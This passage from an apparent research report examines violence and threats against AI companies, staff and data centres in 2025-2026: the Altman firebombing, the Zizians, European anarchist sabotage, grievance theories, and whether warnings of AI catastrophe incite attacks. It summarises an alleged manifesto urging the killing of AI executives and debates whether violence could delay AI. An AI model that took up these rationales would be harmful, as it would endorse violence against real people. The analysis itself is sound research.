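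In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) examined the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and concluded that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been recruiting well before December. The book claims, for instance, that no publication printed the first announcement by Martin's follower Charles Laughead, but a magazine printed it in September 1954 and a sequel in October. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955 a UFO magazine quoted Martin as denying that she had really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

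The researchers also interfered. Martin believed Riecken was spiritually important and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken belittled her first explanation and walked out. He then came back and announced that his doubts had vanished, and Martin wrote a new message saying the group's goodness had saved the world. This message was the book's main example of believers explaining away a failure. Another observer invented a mystical dream about a flood, which the group took as confirmation.

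Kelly's evidence is strongest on the recruiting and the interference, and more mixed on belief. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens for years, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. He infers that they gave up the prophecy mainly from the fact that they never promoted it again, but they may have kept quiet out of embarrassment. His findings also don't refute cognitive dissonance theory in general, because psychologists have tested it in many other ways.

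Later studies nevertheless support Kelly's doubts about the book's main claim. He cites research on a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group, neither of which recruited more after its predictions failed. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their own predictions failed. Kelly adds that groups that collapsed are hard to study, so studies claiming that groups usually survive a failed prophecy miss many of them.

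None of these groups became violent, so a failed date seems more likely to weaken a movement than to make it dangerous. Aum is not a counterexample, because none of Asahara's dates for the war had passed when his followers attacked the subway, though his plan to prevent the war had failed.

### The Zizians

The group the press calls the Zizians grew out of circles in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members worried that AI could destroy humanity. Its name comes from "Ziz", the online name of Jack LaSota, whom prosecutors and reporters describe as its leader. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) links the group to six deaths. The dead are a couple in Pennsylvania, a landlord in California, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two people associated with the group. One of those two died in an earlier fight with the landlord, and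 the other died in a shootout with the agent.

By August 2025, prosecutors had charged people over the landlord's death in California and the agent's in Vermont. Prosecutors in the Vermont case announced that they would seek the death penalty. In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged a member with murdering her parents in 2022. The couple died at their home on her 30th birthday, according to the Associated Press' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Ramer (2026), in the agency's full report, adds that the authorities do not believe she acted alone. In November 2026, LaSota was preparing to represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland unrelated to the deaths.

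Accounts differ on how much beliefs about AI mattered. In one, they were central. LaSota came to the Bay Area to work on AI risk, and someone who thinks the fate of all life depends on a few people may decide that ordinary rules no longer apply to them. In the other, beliefs about AI explain little because the group had its own doctrines, including militant veganism, a theory that the two halves of the brain can be separate persons, and a principle of never giving in to threats. The group had also fallen out with the wider AI-risk community, and in 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against an organisation in that community.

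The choice of victims fits the second account better. None of the four victims from outside the group had a known role in AI. The landlord was expected to testify about an earlier attack on him, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to silence him. The first account may still help explain why these people found each other and took their ideas so seriously. Beliefs about AI therefore seem to explain how the group formed better than they explain the killings. The case is weak evidence about how such beliefs affect the many people who hold them but never join such a group.

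### What carries over to individuals

Much of what made Aum dangerous is absent when a person acts alone. No group confines him for trying to leave or orders him to kill a friend, and he does not belong to a circle of followers where each act of violence makes the next one easier to accept.

A sense of duty carries over more easily. McCauley and Moskalenko put people who feel a personal duty to act at the top of their pyramid of opinions. That sense of duty also roughly distinguishes Aum's followers from Koresh's, who were waiting for God. Someone who thinks the world is about to end may only stockpile supplies. He is more worrying if he has concluded that he personally has to prevent the end or bring it about. Lubrano's anti-technology extremists have reached that conclusion, at least in theory, because they want individuals to hasten a collapse they already expect.

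The sense that time is running out may also apply to lone actors. Wessinger treats a predicted date that keeps moving closer as a sign of how persecuted a group feels. A lone actor's shrinking deadline could similarly reflect setbacks in his own life more than events in the world. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Of these cases, the later Solar Temple deaths come closest to violence without direction. The surviving members had no leader to obey, but they still had their beliefs and the example of the earlier deaths. A lone actor can find such beliefs and examples online without ever having belonged to a group. But the Solar Temple's members had lived with their beliefs for years among people who shared them.

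Waco and the Freemen standoff suggest that officials should avoid acting like the enemy a believer expects. This may apply equally to lone actors, although both examples involve groups with spokesmen who could negotiate. A lone actor has nobody to negotiate for him unless a relative or friend is still in touch.

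## Who has attacked or threatened AI targets, and why?

Two sets of people have attacked or threatened AI targets since 2025. In Europe, anarchist cells have burned power cables and building sites and published statements explaining why. In the United States, individuals with no known ties to a militant group have threatened AI staff, and prosecutors accuse one of them of trying to kill a chief executive. Researchers have proposed several explanations based on the harm people think AI does. These account fairly well for the choice of targets, but not for why so few of the people who feel harmed become violent.

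### The incidents

The evidence for most of these incidents comes from police, prosecutors, reporters or the attackers' own statements rather than a trial. The table therefore separates what is reasonably well established from allegations and claims. An anonymous claim of responsibility is fairly weak evidence, since anyone can write one.

| Date | Incident | Reasonably well established | Alleged or claimed |
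|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Threat to OpenAI staff in San Francisco | OpenAI told staff to stay inside | A former Stop AI organiser wanted to hurt them (alleged) |
| November 2025 | Fire at a data-centre building site in Meudon, France | The fire | An anarchist cell lit it over surveillance and Gaza (claimed) |
| January 2026 | Fire on power cables in Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | The Vulkangruppe did it, partly because of AI (claimed) |
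| 6 April 2026 | Shots at a councilman's home in Indianapolis | The shooting and a note about data centres | The shooter wanted to stop a data centre (inferred from the note) |
| 7 April 2026 | Incendiary devices at a research centre's building site in Pisa | The attack | Anarchists did it over military research (claimed) |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home | A burned gate and an arrest at OpenAI's headquarters | The arrested man meant to kill Altman (alleged) |
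| 12 April 2026 | Gunfire near Altman's home | Two arrests for negligent discharge | Somebody fired toward the house (alleged) |
| 15 April 2026 | Man in Anthropic's lobby | He said an executive would be killed; no arrest | Unclear whether he was threatening or warning |
| November 2026 | Threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | South Korean police searched a man's home | He was joking (apparently) |

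### Threats against staff

In November 2025, OpenAI employees had to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at the San Francisco offices, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Briefly's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* adds that internal messages named the man, who was previously associated with the protest group Stop AI and had visited the company's sites. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Office After Activist Threat Raises Alarm* reports that police thought he might have bought weapons. But a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that day that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

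The man's past involvement with Stop AI is weak evidence that the group wanted violence. Both outlets call him a former associate, and the group's moderators also warned the man now accused of attacking Altman's home not to discuss violence.

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported more threats in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Records showed that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. On 15 April, a man got into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He may have been making a threat, passing on a real warning or suffering from a delusion. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest.

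That same month, someone who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as "punishment" for something he said the company had stolen. If that account is right, he had a personal grievance against one company, which is different from fearing what AI will do to humanity.

Ellis and colleagues report a surge in violent rhetoric and threats, but only one serious attempt to hurt anyone. Closer attention may explain part of the surge, because guards and employees are more likely to report an odd visitor in the week after someone firebombs a chief executive's home.

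In November 2026 a South Korean man told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he was apparently joking, after the chatbot's answers had frustrated him. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed his messages and user data to the FBI, and that South Korean police searched his home but found nothing dangerous. A count of threats against AI companies that included both him and the man in the OpenAI case would be a poor measure of how much danger anyone was in.

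### Sabotage in Europe

The Meudon building site was for an "Artificial Intelligence Campus", a data centre with the heavy power supply and cooling that AI training needs. According to Lubrano, the cell that claimed responsibility for the fire accused the operator, Equinix, of working with companies that develop AI for weapons and border control.

In Berlin, the Vulkangruppe presented its attack on power cables as resistance to the fossil-fuel industry and to AI's demand for electricity. Yet nearly all the households and businesses that lost power had no say in how AI develops. In early April, anarchist cells claimed the attack in Pisa and another on electrical facilities near Bourges, France, that supply arms factories. They objected to the links between technology, research and war. That same week, an alleged admirer of Kaczynski was arrested in Rome.

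It is hard to tell how much AI motivated these attacks. The Vulkangruppe has been attacking railways and power lines since 2011, long before the AI boom. In 2024 it sabotaged the electricity supply of Tesla's factory near Berlin, stopping production for several days. Other anarchists cut power around Grenoble in 2022 to target two companies, a semiconductor maker and a maker of microelectronic components. AI may have given such cells a new reason for attacks they would have carried out anyway. Without a proper count of attacks before and after the AI boom, nobody can show that AI has made these groups more active.

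These attackers also seem to work in cells, so they don't fit the definition of a lone actor. The American cases are more relevant to lone-actor violence, but there are fewer of them.

### The shots in Indianapolis

Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, said he woke to gunfire at about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026. Somebody had fired 13 rounds into his home and left a note under the doormat that read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, he had supported a data-centre project in his district that residents were protesting over its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood.

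The note and the timing make the project a likely motive. But the shooter has not been identified, so we don't know whether that person acted alone or had some other quarrel with Gibson. Someone can also oppose a data centre without opposing AI. People who live near a site may worry about noise, water or their electricity bills, whether or not the site is used for AI.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

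The best-documented case is that of Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and threw a firebomb at Altman's home at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April, setting a gate on fire. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

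Surveillance cameras recorded both incidents, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The dispute is therefore mostly about the accused man's intent and state of mind.

To show what Moreno-Gama intended, prosecutors rely heavily on a document called "Your Last Warning", which police say he was carrying. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes it as a call to kill the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, with a list of names and addresses. In it he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join his movement. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived "by some miracle", he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama also allegedly emailed a version to his former college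 on the day of the attack.

He had warned in a Substack post that the race to build advanced AI would probably lead to human extinction. Months before the attack, he reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives in a podcast interview (Lubrano, 2026, *A Silent Escalation*). The word refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. With hindsight the remark looks like leakage, but Mangione has many admirers online, so anyone who heard it could easily have taken it for bravado.

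The writings that prosecutors cite are about AI, not technology in general. If the writings are genuine, the attack targeted technology, but they are not evidence that he was an anti-technology extremist in Kaczynski's sense.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, offered a different explanation on 1 May, saying that he had a history of autism and mental illness and seemed to have acted in an acute mental health crisis. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems and that she saw somebody who "understood what he believed his mission to be". Four days later he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. Ward said the defendant had been campaigning for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, according to Newsday (2026), and his parents said he had never harmed anyone and that his mental health problems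 had begun only recently. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, Ward accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into an attempted murder case to win a billionaire's support.

On 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of normal prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence was not pursuing diversion at that point. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now in treatment. The diagnosis weakens the claim that there is no sign of mental illness, but it does not establish that he was psychotic on 10 April.

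The two accounts are also more compatible than the lawyers suggest. Someone with psychosis can still plan a journey and sincerely fear a danger that many healthy people also fear. As with the gunman who attacked the CDC, illness might help explain why the defendant became violent, and his beliefs might help explain why he chose Altman. A court has to decide whether he meant to kill, which is a narrower question than why he acted.

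The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eight state charges over the home and three over the headquarters, and a conviction could bring between 19 years and life in prison. In the federal case, the defendant faces at least five years if convicted of attempting to destroy property with explosives, and up to ten years for possessing an unregistered firearm. Neither set of charges includes terrorism. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said in April that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

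On 8 July the state judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Moreno-Gama is presumed innocent unless convicted.

Police have also looked into whether he had help. On 8 April a young woman phoned his San Francisco hotel to ask for a late checkout for him, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, for reasons the authorities have not given, and came back the next day. By June police were still trying to identify the woman.

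The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend could have made it without knowing why he was in the city. Even if she knowingly helped him, he would still count as a lone actor unless she or someone else was directing him.

Gunfire near Altman's home two days after the firebombing does not belong on a list of attacks unless later evidence shows that Altman was the target, though some reports call it a second attack. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun so carelessly that somebody could get hurt. California has a more serious offence for deliberately shooting at an occupied home.

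### Three kinds of grievance and two kinds of target

Lubrano explains violence against technology through three kinds of grievance. A *material* grievance is about lost work, exploitation or growing inequality. An *ontological* grievance is about technology's effect on people's sense of who they are, such as a loss of meaning or of control over their lives. An *existential* grievance is the belief that technology threatens the survival of humanity, nature or civilisation. AI can provoke all three, which Lubrano gives as one reason it has become such a prominent target.

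He finds these grievances mainly in eco-extremism, eco-fascism and insurrectionary anarchism, whose followers favour immediate attacks by small groups over building a mass movement. Some attacks target people, such as executives and researchers, to set an example, an old idea that anarchists call "propaganda of the deed". Others damage infrastructure that the technological system depends on, to hasten its collapse.

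The European sabotage fits this scheme well. Anarchists carried it out, targeted infrastructure, and explained their actions in terms Lubrano had already described. The firebombing at Altman's home fits part of it. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote in his document that he had to set an example if he was going to encourage others to kill, which closely matches the idea of propaganda of the deed.

But he seems to have come from none of the three milieus, and nobody has linked the Indianapolis shooter to one either. Lubrano accepts that people without such ties can commit this kind of violence, but his explanation for them has to rest on grievances alone. His three categories of grievance are so broad that almost any complaint about AI fits at least one. They are useful for sorting what attackers say about themselves, but it is hard to think of an attack on AI that would be evidence against them.

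The two tracks also overlap in practice. The Indianapolis shooter attacked a person's home, apparently because of a piece of infrastructure, and Moreno-Gama allegedly went from a person's home to a company's building within an hour.

Lubrano worries that the attack on Altman will inspire imitators, much as the killing of Thompson apparently influenced Moreno-Gama. Some people online approved of the firebombing, and one wrote that it "should be a nightly occurrence". But the word "Luigi'ing" is better evidence of admiration than of motive, as with earlier suspected copycats.

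### Harm without an obvious culprit

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism scholar at the Royal Military College of Canada, builds on Lubrano's work but thinks AI produces a distinct kind of grievance. His central idea is the *accountability gap*, which arises when an AI system contributes to harm and no identifiable person can be held responsible. For example, an algorithm might reject someone's claim for benefits because of design choices that engineers made months earlier without knowing the claimant existed, and no official would have decided to refuse that person.

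He then argues that people who suffer harm look for somebody to blame. If they cannot find the person who made the decision that harmed them, they may blame whoever or whatever represents the system, such as a famous chief executive, a local politician or a data centre. If the executive has bodyguards, an attacker may turn to someone easier to reach.

Veilleux-Lepage also describes a *tempo problem*. Societies have usually absorbed new technologies through labour law, welfare, courts and regulators, which take years or decades to adapt. Electricity took several decades to reach nearly every American home, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. When harm arrives faster than institutions can respond, people may conclude that they have no legitimate way to get redress, and some may turn to violence.

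The accountability gap could explain why someone might attack a data centre over a decision that no one in the building made, but it fits the American cases less well. Gibson had publicly supported the project, so he was not standing in for an unknown decision-maker. Moreno-Gama, who believed that AI companies were putting humanity at risk, allegedly had no trouble deciding whom to blame, since the people who run those companies are easy to name. Veilleux-Lepage himself treats the fear of extinction as a separate case, because the harm has not happened yet and so nobody has had to work out who caused it. The gap would better explain an attack on a visible stand-in by someone who had lost a job or a benefit to an algorithm, but none of the incidents above clearly follows that pattern.

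The tempo problem is harder to judge, because it depends on whether people think the legitimate routes are closed. For data centres, those routes often work. Between March and June 2025, projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch. But a resident who has just lost a council vote may still feel powerless, even if opponents have won elsewhere. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether threats and attacks are less common where residents have a real say over such projects than where they have none.

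### The Luddites and the 5G fires

Writers on AI often compare today's attackers with the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. They destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months. The journalist Brian Merchant argues that they were skilled workers, not enemies of technology, and that the new machinery was destroying their livelihoods when they had no institution to turn to. The comparison supports the idea that people break machines when they have a material grievance and no other remedy.

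The history of the Luddites is less useful for understanding lone actors, because the Luddites worked in groups and attacked machines in their own trades. Moreno-Gama's alleged complaint was about extinction, and there is no sign that he had lost a job to AI.

It is also unclear why machine-breaking ended. Veilleux-Lepage notes that the violence seems to have receded where regulation and welfare arrived, but says this does not prove they were the cause. The British government also sent thousands of troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Anyone who cites the Luddites as evidence that reform prevents violence has to show that repression was not the cause. Machine-breaking was also not always futile. In 1830 English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, and economic historians have found that the machines then spread more slowly in the affected counties.

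In spring 2020, a conspiracy theory linking 5G, then a new mobile network, to COVID-19 spread on social media. Attackers destroyed about 90 mobile-phone masts in the United Kingdom, and there were similar attacks in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands.

The 5G theory was false, which shows that people may attack a technology that injures no one if they believe it does. Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI could provoke worse, because some of the harms that people attribute to it are real or at least documented. That may be right, but real harms don't necessarily provoke worse violence than imagined ones. The people who burned masts thought the network was making them and their families ill at that moment, in the middle of a frightening pandemic. Most worries about AI are less immediate. A true grievance can also lead to a lawsuit or a new law, which a false one usually can't.

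### A common grievance and a rare act

All of these explanations have the same problem, which Veilleux-Lepage calls the base-rate challenge. Hundreds of millions of people have economic worries, frustrations with institutions or personal complaints of the kind he describes, but when he wrote, fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on a grievance about AI. If, hypothetically, 300 million people felt wronged or threatened by AI and 30 of them attacked somebody in a given year, which is far more than anyone has documented, only one in ten million of them would have turned violent that year.

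Narrowing the group by age and opinion helps only a little. In an NBC poll in March 2026, unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by 44 percentage points among Americans aged 18 to 34. Moreno-Gama is in that age group, but so are tens of millions of others. Even approval of violence is common. In an Emerson College poll about a week after Thompson's murder, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. That would be millions of people, and almost none of them have attacked an executive.

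Veilleux-Lepage replies that he is describing a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. In his view, grievances make radicalisation possible, and the usual processes then radicalise a small number of people. This answers the charge that his theory predicts mass violence, but it also weakens the theory. If hundreds of millions of people meet a condition, we would expect most attackers to meet it even if it had no influence on them, just as most attackers own a phone.

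A stronger explanation would predict who attacks and where. For instance, if economic displacement matters, people who have lost work to AI should be more likely to attack than people of the same age and sex who have not. If the burden of data centres matters, attacks should be more common near them than in similar towns without one. There are far too few known cases for either test, and the attackers in Indianapolis and Meudon remain unidentified.

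The grievances better explain the choice of target. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone has a reason to focus on OpenAI, while someone who objects to a data centre has a reason to focus on the councillor who voted for it. Knowing these grievances can help an organisation judge whether it might attract such anger, but not which of its critics, if any, are dangerous.

### The insiders who have not attacked

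Veilleux-Lepage also predicts that some attackers will be insiders, including workers who lose their jobs, or the respect that came with them, to machines. His closest example is a warehouse worker whom federal prosecutors accuse of setting fire to a distribution centre in Ontario, California, in April 2026, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. The man allegedly filmed himself complaining about his wages and comparing what he had done to Thompson's killing. The case shows that an angry employee can do enormous damage, but he did not mention AI, so it isn't evidence that AI would provoke such an attack.

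The other type is the disenchanted AI researcher, who comes to believe that he has helped build something catastrophic and that no institution will stop it. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that there is no documented case of such a person planning or committing political violence. He compares the type to Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked American government secrets after losing faith in official channels. He suggests that an AI researcher might go further than leaking, because publicity seems pointless to someone who thinks the harm is irreversible and institutions have no time left to act.

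Insiders could attack AI targets, but their behaviour so far suggests otherwise. Several senior people have left AI companies over safety and said so publicly. An expert who resigns can talk to journalists, advise legislators or work for a critic of the industry, and will probably get a hearing. A 20-year-old student with the same fears has far fewer ways to be heard. If a lack of legitimate options pushes people toward violence, insiders should be among the least likely to attack.

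## Do public warnings about AI catastrophe make violence more likely?

Warnings that AI could kill everyone may give some people a reason for violence, but nobody has measured whether these warnings lead to more attacks. The closest research, on other kinds of political language, gives more reason to worry about vilifying people than about describing a danger.

### From a warning to an attack

The argument that warnings lead to violence has three steps:

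1. Some people come to believe that AI will kill everyone.
2. Some of them conclude that lawful ways of preventing this have failed.
3. A few of those infer that violence is justified.

Very few people have to reach the third step for there to be an attack.

In Veilleux-Lepage's version, the attacker has little to add to the case already made in writing on AI safety. That writing names the people and companies responsible and describes the harm, how it would come about, and governments' failure to prevent it, often all in one document. Some of it comes from the people building the systems. A reader who accepted all of it would only have to decide for himself that no lawful means remain and that he must therefore act.

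This leaves out that the attacker must also believe violence would help. The best-known writers on AI risk say it would not, so he has to reject part of what they tell him.

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, some people blamed those who had warned of AI catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports a more careful version of this argument from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, who argued that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence.

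The accused man had used a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages in about two years and had no role in the group. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. In December 2025 he wrote that it was close to midnight and "time to actually act", words that could just as well describe going to a demonstration.

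His presence there does not show that the group influenced him. The rhetoric may have affected him, or he may have joined because he was already worried, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI and shares the fear of extinction.

### What the advocates reply

The first reply is that the warning may be true. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) mocks the argument that AI cannot be deadly because somebody might use the belief that it is deadly to argue for violence. He is right that the possible misuse of a claim is no evidence against it. If the danger is real, people also need to be able to discuss it to prevent it. But a true warning can still move somebody to violence, so this reply does not settle whether advocates should choose their words differently.

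Advocates also condemn violence, and did so quickly in April. PauseAI rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, says she expelled the founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in non-violent protests. Stop AI said its current leaders were committed to non-violence in their actions and statements. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

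Yudkowsky argues that violence would fail because, if one executive quit or one company closed, others would hire the researchers and buy the computer chips. In his view, a ban would have to cover every country, because a dangerous system could come from anywhere. He thinks shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity.

An attacker might answer that a delay is worthwhile because it gives governments time to agree on a ban. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the man who threw the firebomb may have reasoned this way. To meet that objection, advocates need to show that violence makes an agreement less likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum post, argues that violence would damage the international cooperation that a ban would need. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about politics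 and is less certain than the fact that companies can replace their staff.

Some critics object to the argument that violence wouldn't work, since it seems to imply that violence would be fine if it did. Mowshowitz answers that it would be immoral even then, and that advocates dwell on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is wrong. Other critics have taunted advocates for being too cowardly to act on their beliefs. Nate Soares, another prominent writer on AI risk, answered the claim that merely talking about extinction incites violence by saying that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones".

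Yudkowsky's proposal does involve force. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries enforcing an international ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He distinguishes this from a private attack because people can know the law in advance and avoid punishment by obeying it. One reader objected that states can be capricious too. But unlike a lone attacker, a government that threatens force under a treaty can negotiate first and hold back if the other side complies.

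Another reply is that nearly everyone who hears the warnings stays peaceful. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in an October 2026 poll. This view is milder than expecting extinction, but the figure gives some idea of how many people are worried. So the warnings alone are not enough to make someone violent. They could still raise the risk, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it.

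### Would silence be safer?

PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would be isolated, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that her group gives people "something other than violence to do". If an attacker has to believe that lawful means are unavailable, silencing lawful campaigners would give him evidence for that belief.

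Veilleux-Lepage agrees that treating opponents of AI as extremists is likely to make violence worse. He cites a comparison of anti-nuclear movements by the scholar Dieter Rucht, which found that governments that engaged with opponents early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them faced more radical opposition. In 1977, for example, police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 at a French nuclear site. But governments may crack down hardest on movements already the most radical, so the comparison probably overstates how much repression contributed.

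A peaceful group cannot restrain everyone who joins it, either. The man accused of threatening OpenAI's staff in November 2025 had co-founded Stop AI. He allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. The group says it removed him that year. Its rules gave the other members grounds to break with him, but if the allegations are true, those rules did not change his mind about violence.

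### The charge against the industry

AI companies have issued many of the same warnings. Hours after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", though he also asked people to tone down their rhetoric (Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that senior staff expressed more fear in private than in the press (quoted in Solnit (2026), *Yes They Want to Kill Us*).

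Anyone who blames campaigners for spreading fear therefore has to explain why the companies are not also to blame. A warning from the people who make a product may well be more convincing than one from a protester.

Industry leaders also describe disruption from AI as inevitable. Altman has said that some categories of jobs could be "totally, totally gone" because of AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in several fields within five years. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation.

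This charge concerns the second step of the argument. An executive who says that the change is coming whatever anyone does is telling people that politics can't work, while a campaigner who warns of catastrophe and asks for a treaty is saying that it still could. Lobbying against regulation may have a similar effect to the executive's message. But no researcher seems to have tested whether hearing that change is inevitable makes people more willing to use violence, so the evidence against the industry is no better than the evidence against its critics.

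People are also angry about AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres in the year to April 2026. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, found that some of the most threatening rhetoric was about local decisions to build data centres. Mowshowitz predicts that most AI-related violence over the next several years will have nothing to do with fears of extinction. If he is right, toning down warnings about extinction would prevent few attacks.

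### Stochastic terrorism

People who blame rhetoric for lone attacks often speak of *stochastic terrorism*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The risk analyst Gordon Woo used the phrase in 2002 for a method of estimating insurers' losses from terrorism. In 2011, an anonymous blogger gave it its current meaning: the use of mass media to provoke attacks that are statistically predictable but individually unpredictable. On this account, a speaker repeatedly portrays some group as a menace, the media spread the message, and eventually a stranger attacks without orders from anyone.

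Amman and Meloy, who study threats, give the 1995 assassination of Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin as an example. For months beforehand, his opponents had vilified him, held mock funerals for him and cited religious rulings under which he was a legitimate target.

Like this kind of campaign, warnings about AI describe a threat to everyone's life that may be close. Most of them lack the campaign's other features. They warn that a technology could kill people, rather than calling a particular man a murderer. When advocates do call someone a murderer, the resemblance is much closer.

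Critics of the concept think it is mainly a way to blame political opponents. Mowshowitz quotes a writer known as Tenobrus, who calls it unfalsifiable and complains that the American left and right have used it against each other. The objection is fair for a single attack, since nobody can show that the attacker would have stayed at home if a speaker had used milder words. But researchers could test the general claim by comparing how often people attack a group when hostile rhetoric is common and when it is rare, though they would have to rule out that the same events caused both the rhetoric and the attacks.

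The concept has little legal force in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A general warning about extinction falls far short of that standard.

### What experiments say about violent language

In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe tested the narrower question of whether violent metaphors increase support for political violence. He randomly assigned people to read political messages that used mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a goal, or similar messages in neutral words. The metaphors increased support mainly among people who already had aggressive personalities.

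Because Kalmoe assigned the messages at random, the wording must have caused the difference. His result also suggests that a message can influence the people one would worry about most even if it leaves most of its audience unaffected. But he measured opinions right after people read a short text, and he tested combat metaphors, not predictions of disaster. The experiment is a reason to avoid the language of war, but it gives little evidence about whether an honest estimate of the danger does any harm.

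A 2026 study addresses the subject more directly but is weaker evidence of cause. It found "a robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, according to GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). Fear may increase that support, but people who are generally anxious or angry may also be more likely to report both.

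Public opinion cannot settle whether warnings about AI catastrophe make violence more likely. PRRI's *Americans Point to Political Leaders' Failing to Condemn Their Followers' Violent Rhetoric* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of Americans said leaders' failure to condemn such rhetoric contributes a lot to violence. The respondents had no special knowledge of the rhetoric's effects, though their view may be a good reason for leaders to condemn it.

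### The UnitedHealthcare killing and the polls

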